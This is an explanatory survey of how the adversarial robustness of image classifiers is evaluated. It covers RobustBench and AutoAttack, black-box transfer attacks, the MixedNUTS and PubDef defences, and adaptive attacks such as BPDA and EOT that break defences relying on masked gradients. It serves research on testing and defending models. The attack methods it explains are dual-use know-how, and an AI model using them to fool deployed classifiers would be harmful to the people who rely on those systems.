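RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the attack themselves instead of relying on the model designers' results, and they require a public paper and a copy of the model's weights. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 also has a separate L2 ranking with a budget of 0.5.

Croce and colleagues also accept only models whose gradients with respect to the image are generally non-zero. A defence that rounds pixel values to a few levels breaks this rule because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, which leaves gradient-based attacks without a usable gradient.

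The model must also give the same output each time it sees the same image. Randomness makes gradients noisy and robust accuracy harder to define, because the model's prediction for an image can change from one run to the next. AutoAttack can partly deal with this by averaging 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein tried that in nine evaluations of randomized defences. Robust accuracy was lower than claimed in all nine, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven. But no standard test works reliably on all randomized defences.

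Finally, the model can't run an optimization loop while classifying an image, for example to clean the image first. Computing a gradient through the whole loop is difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

These rules may exclude some robust defences. Croce and colleagues accept this because the excluded defences need custom attacks, and AutoAttack could greatly overestimate their robustness.

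AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model follows the rules. On the *k*-winners-take-all network, Square lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. This is a warning sign, because an attack with access to the gradients should normally do better than a random search like Square. When Croce and colleagues ran Square from 30 starting points instead of one, the accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

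The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found, so a stronger outside attack can replace AutoAttack's figure.

In an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, reported in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a CIFAR-10 network with standard training classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but none under AutoAttack. The best robust model listed, from October 2020, classified 65.87% correctly under the same attack.

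*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on the current leaderboards. The best entries for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a model's internal features after training.

| Dataset and budget | Most robust model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Average robust accuracy of all entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 53.44 |
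| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 | 46.69 |

AutoAttack therefore fooled the best ImageNet model on about 21% of the photographs it had classified correctly, less than half the rate for the ResNet-50 at the start of this section. The best CIFAR-10 model failed on about 20%. The newest model on these leaderboards dates from 2024, so researchers may have trained more robust ones since.

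Bunzel also compared each robust model's accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of a standard model of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of all the comparisons used a similar architecture because no standard result was available for the same one, but all the ImageNet comparisons used the same architecture.

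### Cheaper and stronger tests

AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, especially for robust models. An image that survives to the end goes through 1,900 steps of the gradient-based attacks and up to 5,000 queries. If 35% of 5,000 photographs survive, attacking those alone takes more than three million steps.

Much of this effort has little effect on the measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 percentage points higher than RobustBench's. The shorter test is good enough for comparing models that were all evaluated with it, but not for comparing one of them with a model on the leaderboard, where neighbouring entries can differ by less than 0.5 points.

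Other researchers have tried to make each attack step more effective. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes the Probability Margin Attack, whose loss compares the probabilities of the correct class and a wrong one instead of their scores. The attack first uses the separate probabilities to find a good starting point, then uses the difference between them. The paper presents this loss as a way to strengthen an existing attack without extra computation. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) cites the Minimum-Margin Attack as a way to get reliable estimates with much less computation.

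To compare attacks fairly, AttackBench gives each one the same number of forward and backward passes through the network. It scores an attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any of the tested attacks found, then averages the scores over many models (*Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025). A perfect score means that no other tested attack found smaller perturbations, but all of them may have missed one.

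Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that fools a model, such as FAB, can also measure robustness at many budgets in a single run. Suppose the smallest perturbations the attack finds for five images are 1.2, 2.8, 4.5, 6 and 9, in units of 1/255. The model's robust accuracy is then at most 80% at 2/255, 60% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks of this kind into ensembles and tests them with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

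Which model looks best can depend on the perturbation budget. One model may keep more accuracy at 4/255 because many images lie just beyond that distance from the decision boundary, then misclassify most of those images at 6/255. A leaderboard with a single budget can't show this. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* tries to predict such changes from quantities that a short attack already produces.

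### How tight is AutoAttack's bound?

On ordinary adversarially trained models, stronger attacks have measured a robust accuracy only slightly lower than AutoAttack's. On the early RobustBench leaderboard, five CIFAR-10 models had a lower robust accuracy in their own papers than under AutoAttack, by only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. Some of those papers had added another attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack. Many researchers have attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and the best and second-best known results were 0.03 points apart when Croce and colleagues compared them.

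AutoAttack remains the usual reference. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date. If an adversarially trained model is deterministic and triggers none of AutoAttack's warnings, a better general-purpose attack would probably lower its accuracy under attack by at most a few tenths of a percentage point, though a larger drop is possible.

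A mathematical certificate can provide a stricter check, because it guarantees a minimum robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained to make such certificates possible. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the certificate guaranteed an accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must lie between the two, so AutoAttack's estimate was at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

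That network may not be typical, even of MNIST models. On eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square lowered accuracy more than any gradient-based attack. Mądry and colleagues' model, for example, kept 88.56% accuracy under Square and 90.57% under the best gradient-based attack. Following these models' gradients is evidently a poor way to find their adversarial examples, so AutoAttack's bound may be looser for them.

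Square was never the strongest component of AutoAttack on the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, which is reassuring. But certificates for the most robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models are usually too weak to confirm AutoAttack's figures. The evidence that the bound is tight for those models therefore comes mainly from different attacks giving similar results, and most of those attacks follow the same gradients.

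## Does a good white-box score predict resistance to black-box attacks?

AutoAttack uses a model's weights, which most real attackers don't have. Djilani and colleagues tested whether models that do well under AutoAttack also resist weaker attackers. They ran 14 black-box attacks on nine ImageNet models from RobustBench, with a budget of 4/255. The attacks were the 13 from their first experiment and SGM, which relies more on gradients that pass through the surrogate's skip connections.

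The nine models use four kinds of defence. Three use plain adversarial training. Four, by Liu and colleagues, add extensive pretraining, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. One uses convolutional layers (a "ConvStem") to shrink the image before a transformer processes it. The last, MixedNUTS, combines a robust model with a standard one. The table gives attack success rates in %. The surrogate-based attacks all use standard surrogates.

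| Model | Defence | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Plain | 50.53 | 1.28 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 20.58 |
| ResNet50 | Plain | 43.84 | 1.68 | 2.92 | 2.83 | 16.05 |
| WideResNet50-2 | Plain | 42.87 | 1.34 | 2.58 | 2.35 | 15.09 |
| ViT-S | ConvStem | 34.76 | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.55 | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 28.01 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 8.90 |
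| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 27.14 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 8.71 |
| Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 25.98 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 8.65 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 25.95 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 8.56 |
| MixedNUTS | Mixed | 25.48 | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.77 | – |

Apart from MixedNUTS, the models that resist AutoAttack better also tend to resist black-box attacks better. From the ResNet18 to the Swin-L, the success rates of AutoAttack, MI-FGSM and BASES fall by roughly half, and Square's falls by more than half. On the seven models with a Square figure in the table, Square succeeds between 32% and 41% as often as AutoAttack. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because AutoAttack includes a longer run of Square.

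Resistance then levels off among the four models by Liu and colleagues. Square fools each of them on 8.6% to 8.9% of images, and most transfer attacks succeed about 1% of the time or less. A simple explanation is that the models also have similar white-box robustness, with AutoAttack rates within about two percentage points of each other. Such low black-box success rates also have little room to fall, but that doesn't fully explain the levelling off, because the models still barely differ at 16/255, where TREMBA succeeds on 16% to 19% of images.

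### Larger models of the same kind

Among the three models with plain adversarial training, larger models better resist AutoAttack and attacks that search directly by querying the target. Square's success rate falls from 20.58% against the ResNet18 (12 million parameters) to 15.09% against the WideResNet50-2 (69 million), and TREMBA's falls from 4.06% to 3.22%.

The pure transfer attacks don't follow this pattern. All ten did best against the middle model, the ResNet50, and so did BASES.

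Size made even less difference to the models by Liu and colleagues. Swin-L has more than twice as many parameters as Swin-B and resists AutoAttack slightly better, but 13 of the 14 black-box attacks succeeded more often against Swin-L, though only slightly. MI-FGSM, for example, succeeded 0.37% of the time against Swin-B and 0.56% against Swin-L, a difference of about ten photographs out of 5,000.

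### What nine models cannot establish

Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, which fits most of their data. They also conclude that large-scale data augmentation is the best defence against black-box attacks, but their nine models aren't enough to establish this. The models by Liu and colleagues differ from the plain ones in architecture, size and pretraining as well as augmentation, and any of these differences could explain their better results. The ConvStem and mixed defences have only one model each, so the experiment can't separate the effect of either defence from that of the model's other features.

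The overall trend also comes largely from comparing two groups of models, each from a single research team, so one unusual model can change it a lot. The rank correlation between the success rates of BASES and AutoAttack is about 0.90 without MixedNUTS, but only 0.33 with it.

### Why MixedNUTS is an exception

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines the outputs of a robust model and a standard one to recover some of the lost accuracy without further training. It builds on a simpler mixture from *Mixing classifiers to alleviate the accuracy-robustness trade-off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi).

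Write $h_i$ for the robust model's probability for class $i$, and let $g_i$ be 1 for the class the standard model chooses and 0 for every other class. The mixture scores each class by

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is at least one half, and it chooses the class with the highest score. If the robust model prefers class $a$ and the standard model prefers class $b$, the robust model prevails over $b$ when

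$$h_a - h_b > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, chosen only for illustration, the robust model has to score its answer more than about 0.67 above any other class. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the standard model calls it a cat. If the robust model gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05, the mixture gives "dog" 0.54 and "cat" 0.43, so the mixture still classifies the photograph correctly.

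Now suppose the photograph is unaltered, and the robust model wrongly gives "wolf" a score of 0.45 and "dog" only 0.35. The standard model correctly classifies the photograph as "dog", which corrects the mistake by raising the score for "dog" to 0.61 and lowering the score for "wolf" to 0.27.

This works because robust models tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. According to Bai and colleagues, their correct answers on attacked images usually have a larger margin than their wrong answers on unaltered ones. MixedNUTS widens that difference by transforming the robust model's scores before it converts them to probabilities:

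$$\tilde h_i = s\,|z_i|^p\,\operatorname{sgn}(z_i), \qquad z_i = \operatorname{Clamp}\big(\operatorname{LN}(h^{\text{score}})_i + c\big)$$

LN rescales the scores for each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The constant $c$ shifts them, and the clamp pulls low scores towards zero. The power $p$ then enlarges high scores much more than low ones. With $p = 3$ and $s = 0.1$, for example, clamped scores of 3 and 1 become 2.7 and 0.1, so the gap between them grows from 2 to 2.6, while the gap between scores of 1.2 and 1.0 shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.07.

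Bai and colleagues choose $s$, $p$, $c$ and $\alpha$ by searching 512 combinations of the first three and calculating $\alpha$ for each. They keep the combinations where at least a set share of the robust model's correct answers on attacked images stay above the margin it needs to prevail. From these, they pick the one where the fewest of the robust model's mistakes on unaltered images are above that margin.

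MixedNUTS keeps most of the robust model's white-box robustness. On CIFAR-100, it gained 7.86 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images over the best unmixed robust model and lost only 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Its ImageNet version ranks second among the nine models on the RobustBench leaderboard, with 58.50% robust accuracy, compared with 59.56% for Swin-L.

MixedNUTS does worse than that rank suggests against attacks from standard surrogates. BASES fools it on 4.77% of images, almost four times the rate for Swin-L. Seven of the 14 attacks, including MI-FGSM and BASES, fool MixedNUTS more often than they fool the plain ResNet50, although AutoAttack fools the ResNet50 far more often.

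Djilani and colleagues suggest that the standard component is the cause. An attack from a standard surrogate will often fool that component, which then adds its whole weight to a wrong class. In the earlier example, suppose the robust model gives "dog" 0.70 and "cat" 0.20. The robust model alone would be right, but the mixture gives "cat" 0.52 and "dog" 0.42. The attacker therefore only needs to lower the robust model's confidence, not change its answer. The photographs that the mixture gets right only because of the standard model are even easier to attack.

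Tests with robust surrogates support this explanation. When MI-FGSM used a standard WideResNet-101-2 as its surrogate, it fooled MixedNUTS on 2.00% of images and Swin-L on 0.51%. With a robust version of the same surrogate, it fooled Swin-L more often than MixedNUTS, on 8.94% of images compared with 7.59%. Of the eleven attacks tested with the robust surrogate, eight fooled MixedNUTS less often than Swin-L. LGV was one of the exceptions, fooling MixedNUTS on 4.90% of images and Swin-L on 1.57%, but its retraining had already erased the surrogate's robustness.

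The anomaly is smaller at a budget of 16/255, where BASES succeeds on 10.12% of images against MixedNUTS. That is still about twice its rate on Swin-L but below its 13.76% on the plain ResNet50. Most attacks that can fool the standard component probably already do so at 4/255, so any further gains have to come from fooling the robust one.

MixedNUTS's white-box score is also uncertain. It did slightly better than Swin-L in the AutoAttack run by Djilani and colleagues, but ranks slightly behind it on the leaderboard. MixedNUTS's standard component outputs only zeros and a one, so an ordinary gradient attack has no slope to follow. Bai and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack to get around this in their own tests. If Djilani and colleagues used the unmodified version, the 25.48% success rate they measured is probably too low.

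### PubDef: resistance without white-box robustness

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) show in *PubDef* that a model with no white-box robustness can still resist many transfer attacks. They assume an attacker who downloads public models and runs known attacks on them, but who can't train a surrogate or send the target many queries. They also assume that the defender keeps the weights secret and blocks query attacks by other means.

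Their method resembles adversarial training, but it computes the perturbations on public models instead of the model in training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}), y\big)\Big]$$

Each $x_{\text{adv},i}$ is a PGD perturbation of the image made on one public model, and $\pi_i$ is that attack's weight. The perturbations don't depend on $\theta$, so the defender can compute them once, before training. Over a typical run of 50 epochs, this method takes roughly half the computation of ordinary adversarial training.

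The choice of public models matters more than their number. For ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues trained on three: a standard model, an adversarially trained one and one trained to cope with corruptions such as noise. For CIFAR-10, they added a model trained against L2 perturbations. Training on all 24 of their public CIFAR-10 models instead of these four raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point.

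They then attacked PubDef with all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, and reported its accuracy under the most successful combination. The baseline for each dataset was the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench with the same architecture. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column excludes mistakes on unaltered images, assuming that the attack never corrected one.

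| Dataset | Model | No attack | Strongest transfer attack | Correctly classified images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 68.8 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained | 68.8 | 32.8 | 52 |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2 | 50.8 | 33 |
| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 63.0 | 36.2 | 43 |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 | 20 |

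On ImageNet, PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images was less than two percentage points below an undefended model's. It also generalized to attacks it had not trained on, with 63.0% accuracy under the strongest of them, compared with 70.6% under the attacks used in training.

But PGD with access to PubDef's weights reduced its accuracy to 0%. Square, a query attack, cut PubDef's ImageNet accuracy to 32.3% with 1,000 queries per image, while the adversarially trained model kept 57.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same attack cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, though adding random noise to its inputs raised this to 79.8%. PubDef is therefore suitable only for a defender who can keep the weights secret and stop query attacks.

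### Why PubDef's baseline looks so weak

Sitawarin and colleagues report that a transfer attack reduced an adversarially trained ImageNet model's accuracy to only 36.2%. In experiments by Djilani and colleagues, transfer attacks from standard surrogate models almost always failed against a model of the same kind.

Part of the difference comes from the metric. An accuracy of 36.2% means an error rate of 63.8%, but 37 points of that error were there before the attack, so the attack added about 27. The 36.2% accuracy also comes from the most damaging of 264 combinations.

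The surrogates probably matter more. Sitawarin and colleagues included six adversarially trained ImageNet models among their 24. Robust surrogates help, but in tests by Djilani and colleagues they never fooled a robust target on more than about 14% of images, so something else must explain a rate of 43%.

The most likely explanation is that one of the surrogates was the target itself. The ImageNet baseline was a ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, and the list of surrogates includes a ResNet-50 by the same team. If they are the same model, the strongest "transfer" attack was a white-box attack. That would explain why it fooled 43% of the correctly classified images, close to the 43.84% that AutoAttack fooled in the tests by Djilani and colleagues.

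The other datasets show the same pattern. The CIFAR-100 baseline, which also seems to be on its dataset's list of surrogates, had a rate of 52%, compared with 19% for the CIFAR-10 baseline, which isn't on its list. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset, though, so the difference may have other causes too. One objection is that the paper's formal definition requires the target to be outside the set of public models. If the tests followed that rule for the baselines, the close match with AutoAttack would be a coincidence.

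A larger perturbation budget is a less likely explanation. The PubDef paper doesn't seem to state its budget, but it was probably no larger than 4/255. With 1,000 queries, Square fooled the ImageNet baseline on only about 9% of the images the baseline had classified correctly, compared with 16.05% in tests by Djilani and colleagues that used the same number of queries and a budget of 4/255.

The comparison is still relevant to a company that deploys a downloaded robust model, because an attacker can download the same model. It is much weaker evidence about adversarial training itself. A fairer baseline would be a newly trained robust model with weights kept as secret as PubDef's.

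### When the white-box score is enough

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so no black-box attack limited to that budget can push the model's accuracy lower. For ordinary adversarially trained models, AutoAttack's score is usually close to the robust accuracy.

For such models, a good white-box score can replace black-box tests for judging whether a model is generally resistant, or which of two models with clearly different scores resists better. The score can't reveal which of two models as close as Swin-B and Swin-L resists better, and it doesn't show how often a realistic attack will succeed. AutoAttack fools Swin-L on about 26% of images, while the black-box rates range from 0.2% for UAP to 12.55% for BASES with robust surrogates.

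A poor white-box score is much weaker evidence about black-box attacks than a good one. PubDef scores zero against white-box attacks but resists most transfer attacks from public models. A defender who relies on secret weights therefore needs black-box tests to measure how much protection the secrecy gives, and a white-box test to find out what would happen if the weights leaked.

Both tests are also needed when a model contains a standard component, as MixedNUTS does, or when it was trained against particular attacks. The black-box tests should use both standard and robust surrogates, along with any public model the target was built from.

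Cox and Bunzel advise testing with both similar and dissimilar surrogates, preferably five or more in total. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1, and suggest about 0.55 or more for the similar surrogates and about 0.35 or less for the dissimilar ones. Choosing surrogates by similarity alone may not be enough, since the set could still consist entirely of standard models.

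## How do adaptive attacks distinguish robustness from a failed attack?

White-box attacks normally do more damage than transferred ones, but Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found adversarially trained networks on which a simple white-box attack did worse than a transferred one. The networks' gradients pointed in directions that didn't help the white-box attack, so it failed and made the networks look more robust than they were.

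A standard attack isn't always enough to distinguish a network like this from a robust one. An adaptive attack can do better because the attacker works out why standard attacks fail on a defence, then designs the attack for that defence.

### When a model's own gradients mislead

Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network that two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had helped to train in earlier work. It was adversarially trained on ImageNet with Step-LL, a one-step variant of FGSM that changes every pixel value by the full budget to push the image towards the class the model considers least likely. The table gives error rates (%) on 10,000 photographs with a budget of 16/256. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of unaltered photographs.

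| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, target's own gradient | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step, transferred from a standard Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| One step, transferred from a standard Inception-ResNet | 42.1 | 35.2 |
| Two steps, target's own gradient | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Random step, then one step on the target's own gradient | 80.0 | 64.8 |

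One step along the network's own gradient caused far more errors than transferred perturbations did on the standard network, but fewer on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified about 6% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly when they were perturbed using its own gradient, and about 18% when the perturbations came from Inception v4.

The cause lies in what one-step adversarial training rewards. Write $x_1$ for the image that the one-step attack produces. Training makes the loss on $x_1$ small, and it can do this in two ways:

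$$L(\theta, x_1, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(\theta, x_1, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

In the left-hand case, no allowed perturbation causes a high loss, so the network is robust. In the right-hand case, harmful perturbations exist but the one-step attack doesn't find them. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. It can arise because the same weights determine both the network's answers and the perturbations used to train it. Training can therefore succeed by making the loss bend sharply around each photograph, so that the slope there is a poor guide to the loss further away.

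The measurements fit this explanation. The one-step attack achieved about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradient was longer on average (0.17 compared with 0.10), so a flat loss doesn't explain the drop. Perturbations computed on that network also worked less well on standard networks. Adversarial training had weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to it.

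The last row of the table shows how little it took to expose the problem. The attacker spends half the budget on a random step $r$, which moves the image away from the sharp bend, and the other half on a single gradient step. For FGSM, this gives

$$x' = x + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\operatorname{sign}(r), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

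The Step-LL version raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It was also more effective than two ordinary gradient steps, so a random direction was more useful than the gradient near the original photograph.

Ensemble adversarial training computes some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, so the weights being trained can't influence those perturbations. The highest error over 20 transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, although the error on unaltered photographs rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. But white-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, did about as much damage as before, so the method made networks more resistant to transferred perturbations without making them robust.

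### Getting round masked gradients

The gradient masking in the Inception network came from training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They found three causes: operations without a useful derivative, randomness, and long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or grows out of control.

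Masking can be hard to spot in a network's design. One defence applied $\log(\exp(z))$ to its outputs, which leaves them mathematically unchanged but made the gradients numerically unstable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a fully differentiable model in which an extra convolutional network in front of the classifier caused strong masking.

Suppose a defence $g$ rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to a network $f$. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't move. But rounding leaves the image almost the same, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if $g$ had done nothing:

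$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker runs the image through the real defence, computes the network's gradient at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to adjust the unrounded image. After enough small steps, a pixel value that started at 0.43 passes 0.45 and rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4.

Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker chooses a smooth function $h$ that behaves much like $g$, and uses its derivatives in place of the missing ones:

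$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx J_h(x)^\top\, \nabla f(g(x))$$

Here $J_h(x)$ is the table of derivatives of $h$, and $\nabla f$ is the network's gradient at the defended image. The attack replaces $g$ with the stand-in only when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used the stand-in to process the image, the attack became much weaker or failed. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

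Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers had attacked it with a method built for such codes and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA, using ramps in place of the jumps between zero and one, reduced this accuracy to 0%.

Randomized defences need a different remedy. If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each image, the gradient for one draw of $t$ may not help on the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages over $n$ draws:

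$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over random draws of the defence's transformation. With 100 independent draws, the random error in the gradient is about a tenth of what it is with one. Athalye and colleagues used EOT on a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that attacking more of the random patterns was computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

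If a defence cleans the image in a long optimization loop, the attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then searching over $z$.

### The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, covering every paper accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The table shows how much robustness remained after their attacks. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 unless the last column gives another.

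| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy left (%) | Budget, if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0 | |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5 | |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0 | 0.005 (normalized L2) |
| Randomly switching off neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0 | |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0 | |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9 | |
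| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55 | 0.005 (normalized L2) |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47 | |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0.015 |

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses, seven of which relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks completely broke six of the seven and partially broke the other, Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with a similar one from a generator. The remaining two defenses were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks couldn't push either below the accuracy its designers had claimed. Mądry and colleagues, who designed one of them, had already run the tests that would have revealed obfuscated gradients.

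Some designers had combined their defence with adversarial training. PixelDefend made the network no more robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding made it less robust, because the network had trained on a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one. Its designers claimed 80% accuracy for the combination, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% of PGD adversarial training alone.

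By 2020, nearly all designers of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected 13 such defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13 without needing new techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

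The researchers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 doesn't tell us how many published defences fail. They chose them before knowing the results and reported every one. None of the 13 was plain PGD adversarial training.

One of them was *k*-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. As an image changes, the loss stays flat for a short distance and then jumps when different activations become the largest, but the gradient describes only the flat part. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack, a standard test, had left a network of this type with 18.50% accuracy, revealing much of the weakness but not all of it.

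Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores change in an unusual way. PGD is easy to catch because it makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong answer. Attacks that minimise the perturbation are also easy to catch, because they stop close to the decision boundary, where noise can change the answer.

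Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by imitating an ordinary picture. They took an unaltered picture $x_t$ of another class and perturbed the attacked image until its scores $z$ were close to those of $x_t$:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten, whereas its designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Averaging the new objective over the noise with EOT reduced detection to 0%. The designers had also tried EOT, but with PGD's usual objective, so they averaged the gradient of the wrong quantity. The attack might not work if the classifier were adversarially trained, because it is harder to make such a classifier's scores match those of another class.

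### Checks that reveal a weak attack

Before designing a new attack, a tester who suspects masking can run several quick checks that can show whether the existing attack is missing adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list some of them, and Carlini and colleagues give a longer checklist.

A white-box attack should beat every black-box attack, because an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. This should hold for almost every image, and it has to be checked image by image because an average can hide images that only the black-box attack fools. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported the opposite. Its white-box attack left the best model with 80% accuracy, while a black-box attack, using perturbations transferred from another adversarially trained model, cut accuracy to 67%.

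An attack with a large enough budget should reduce accuracy to zero. If the attacker can change every pixel value by up to half its range, any picture can be turned into the same uniform grey image. The classifier must give all these grey images the same answer, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it can be right at most 10% of the time. With the full range, the attacker can replace any picture with one from another class. An attack that still fails at these budgets can't be failing because the model is robust. Tramèr and colleagues saw this warning sign in the published tests of a generative classifier, whose accuracy on MNIST stayed above zero even at a budget of 0.5.

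An attack's success rate should level off as steps are added. If doubling the steps fools noticeably more images, the attack had not finished, and the measured accuracy partly reflects when the tester stopped. Extra steps also shouldn't weaken the attack, because an iterative attack should find at least as high a loss as a single step. In the original tests of a defence called Sabre, however, accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports this among several flaws and shows that fixing one line of code was enough to break Sabre.

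Random search shouldn't succeed where gradients fail, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, and trying 10,000 of them is a very inefficient attack. If it finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, PGD was probably following a bad gradient. The check can also reveal other faults. Random perturbations reduced the generative classifier's accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand tries, partly because the classifier misclassified even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time by chance. An attacker could therefore submit the same picture repeatedly until it was misclassified.

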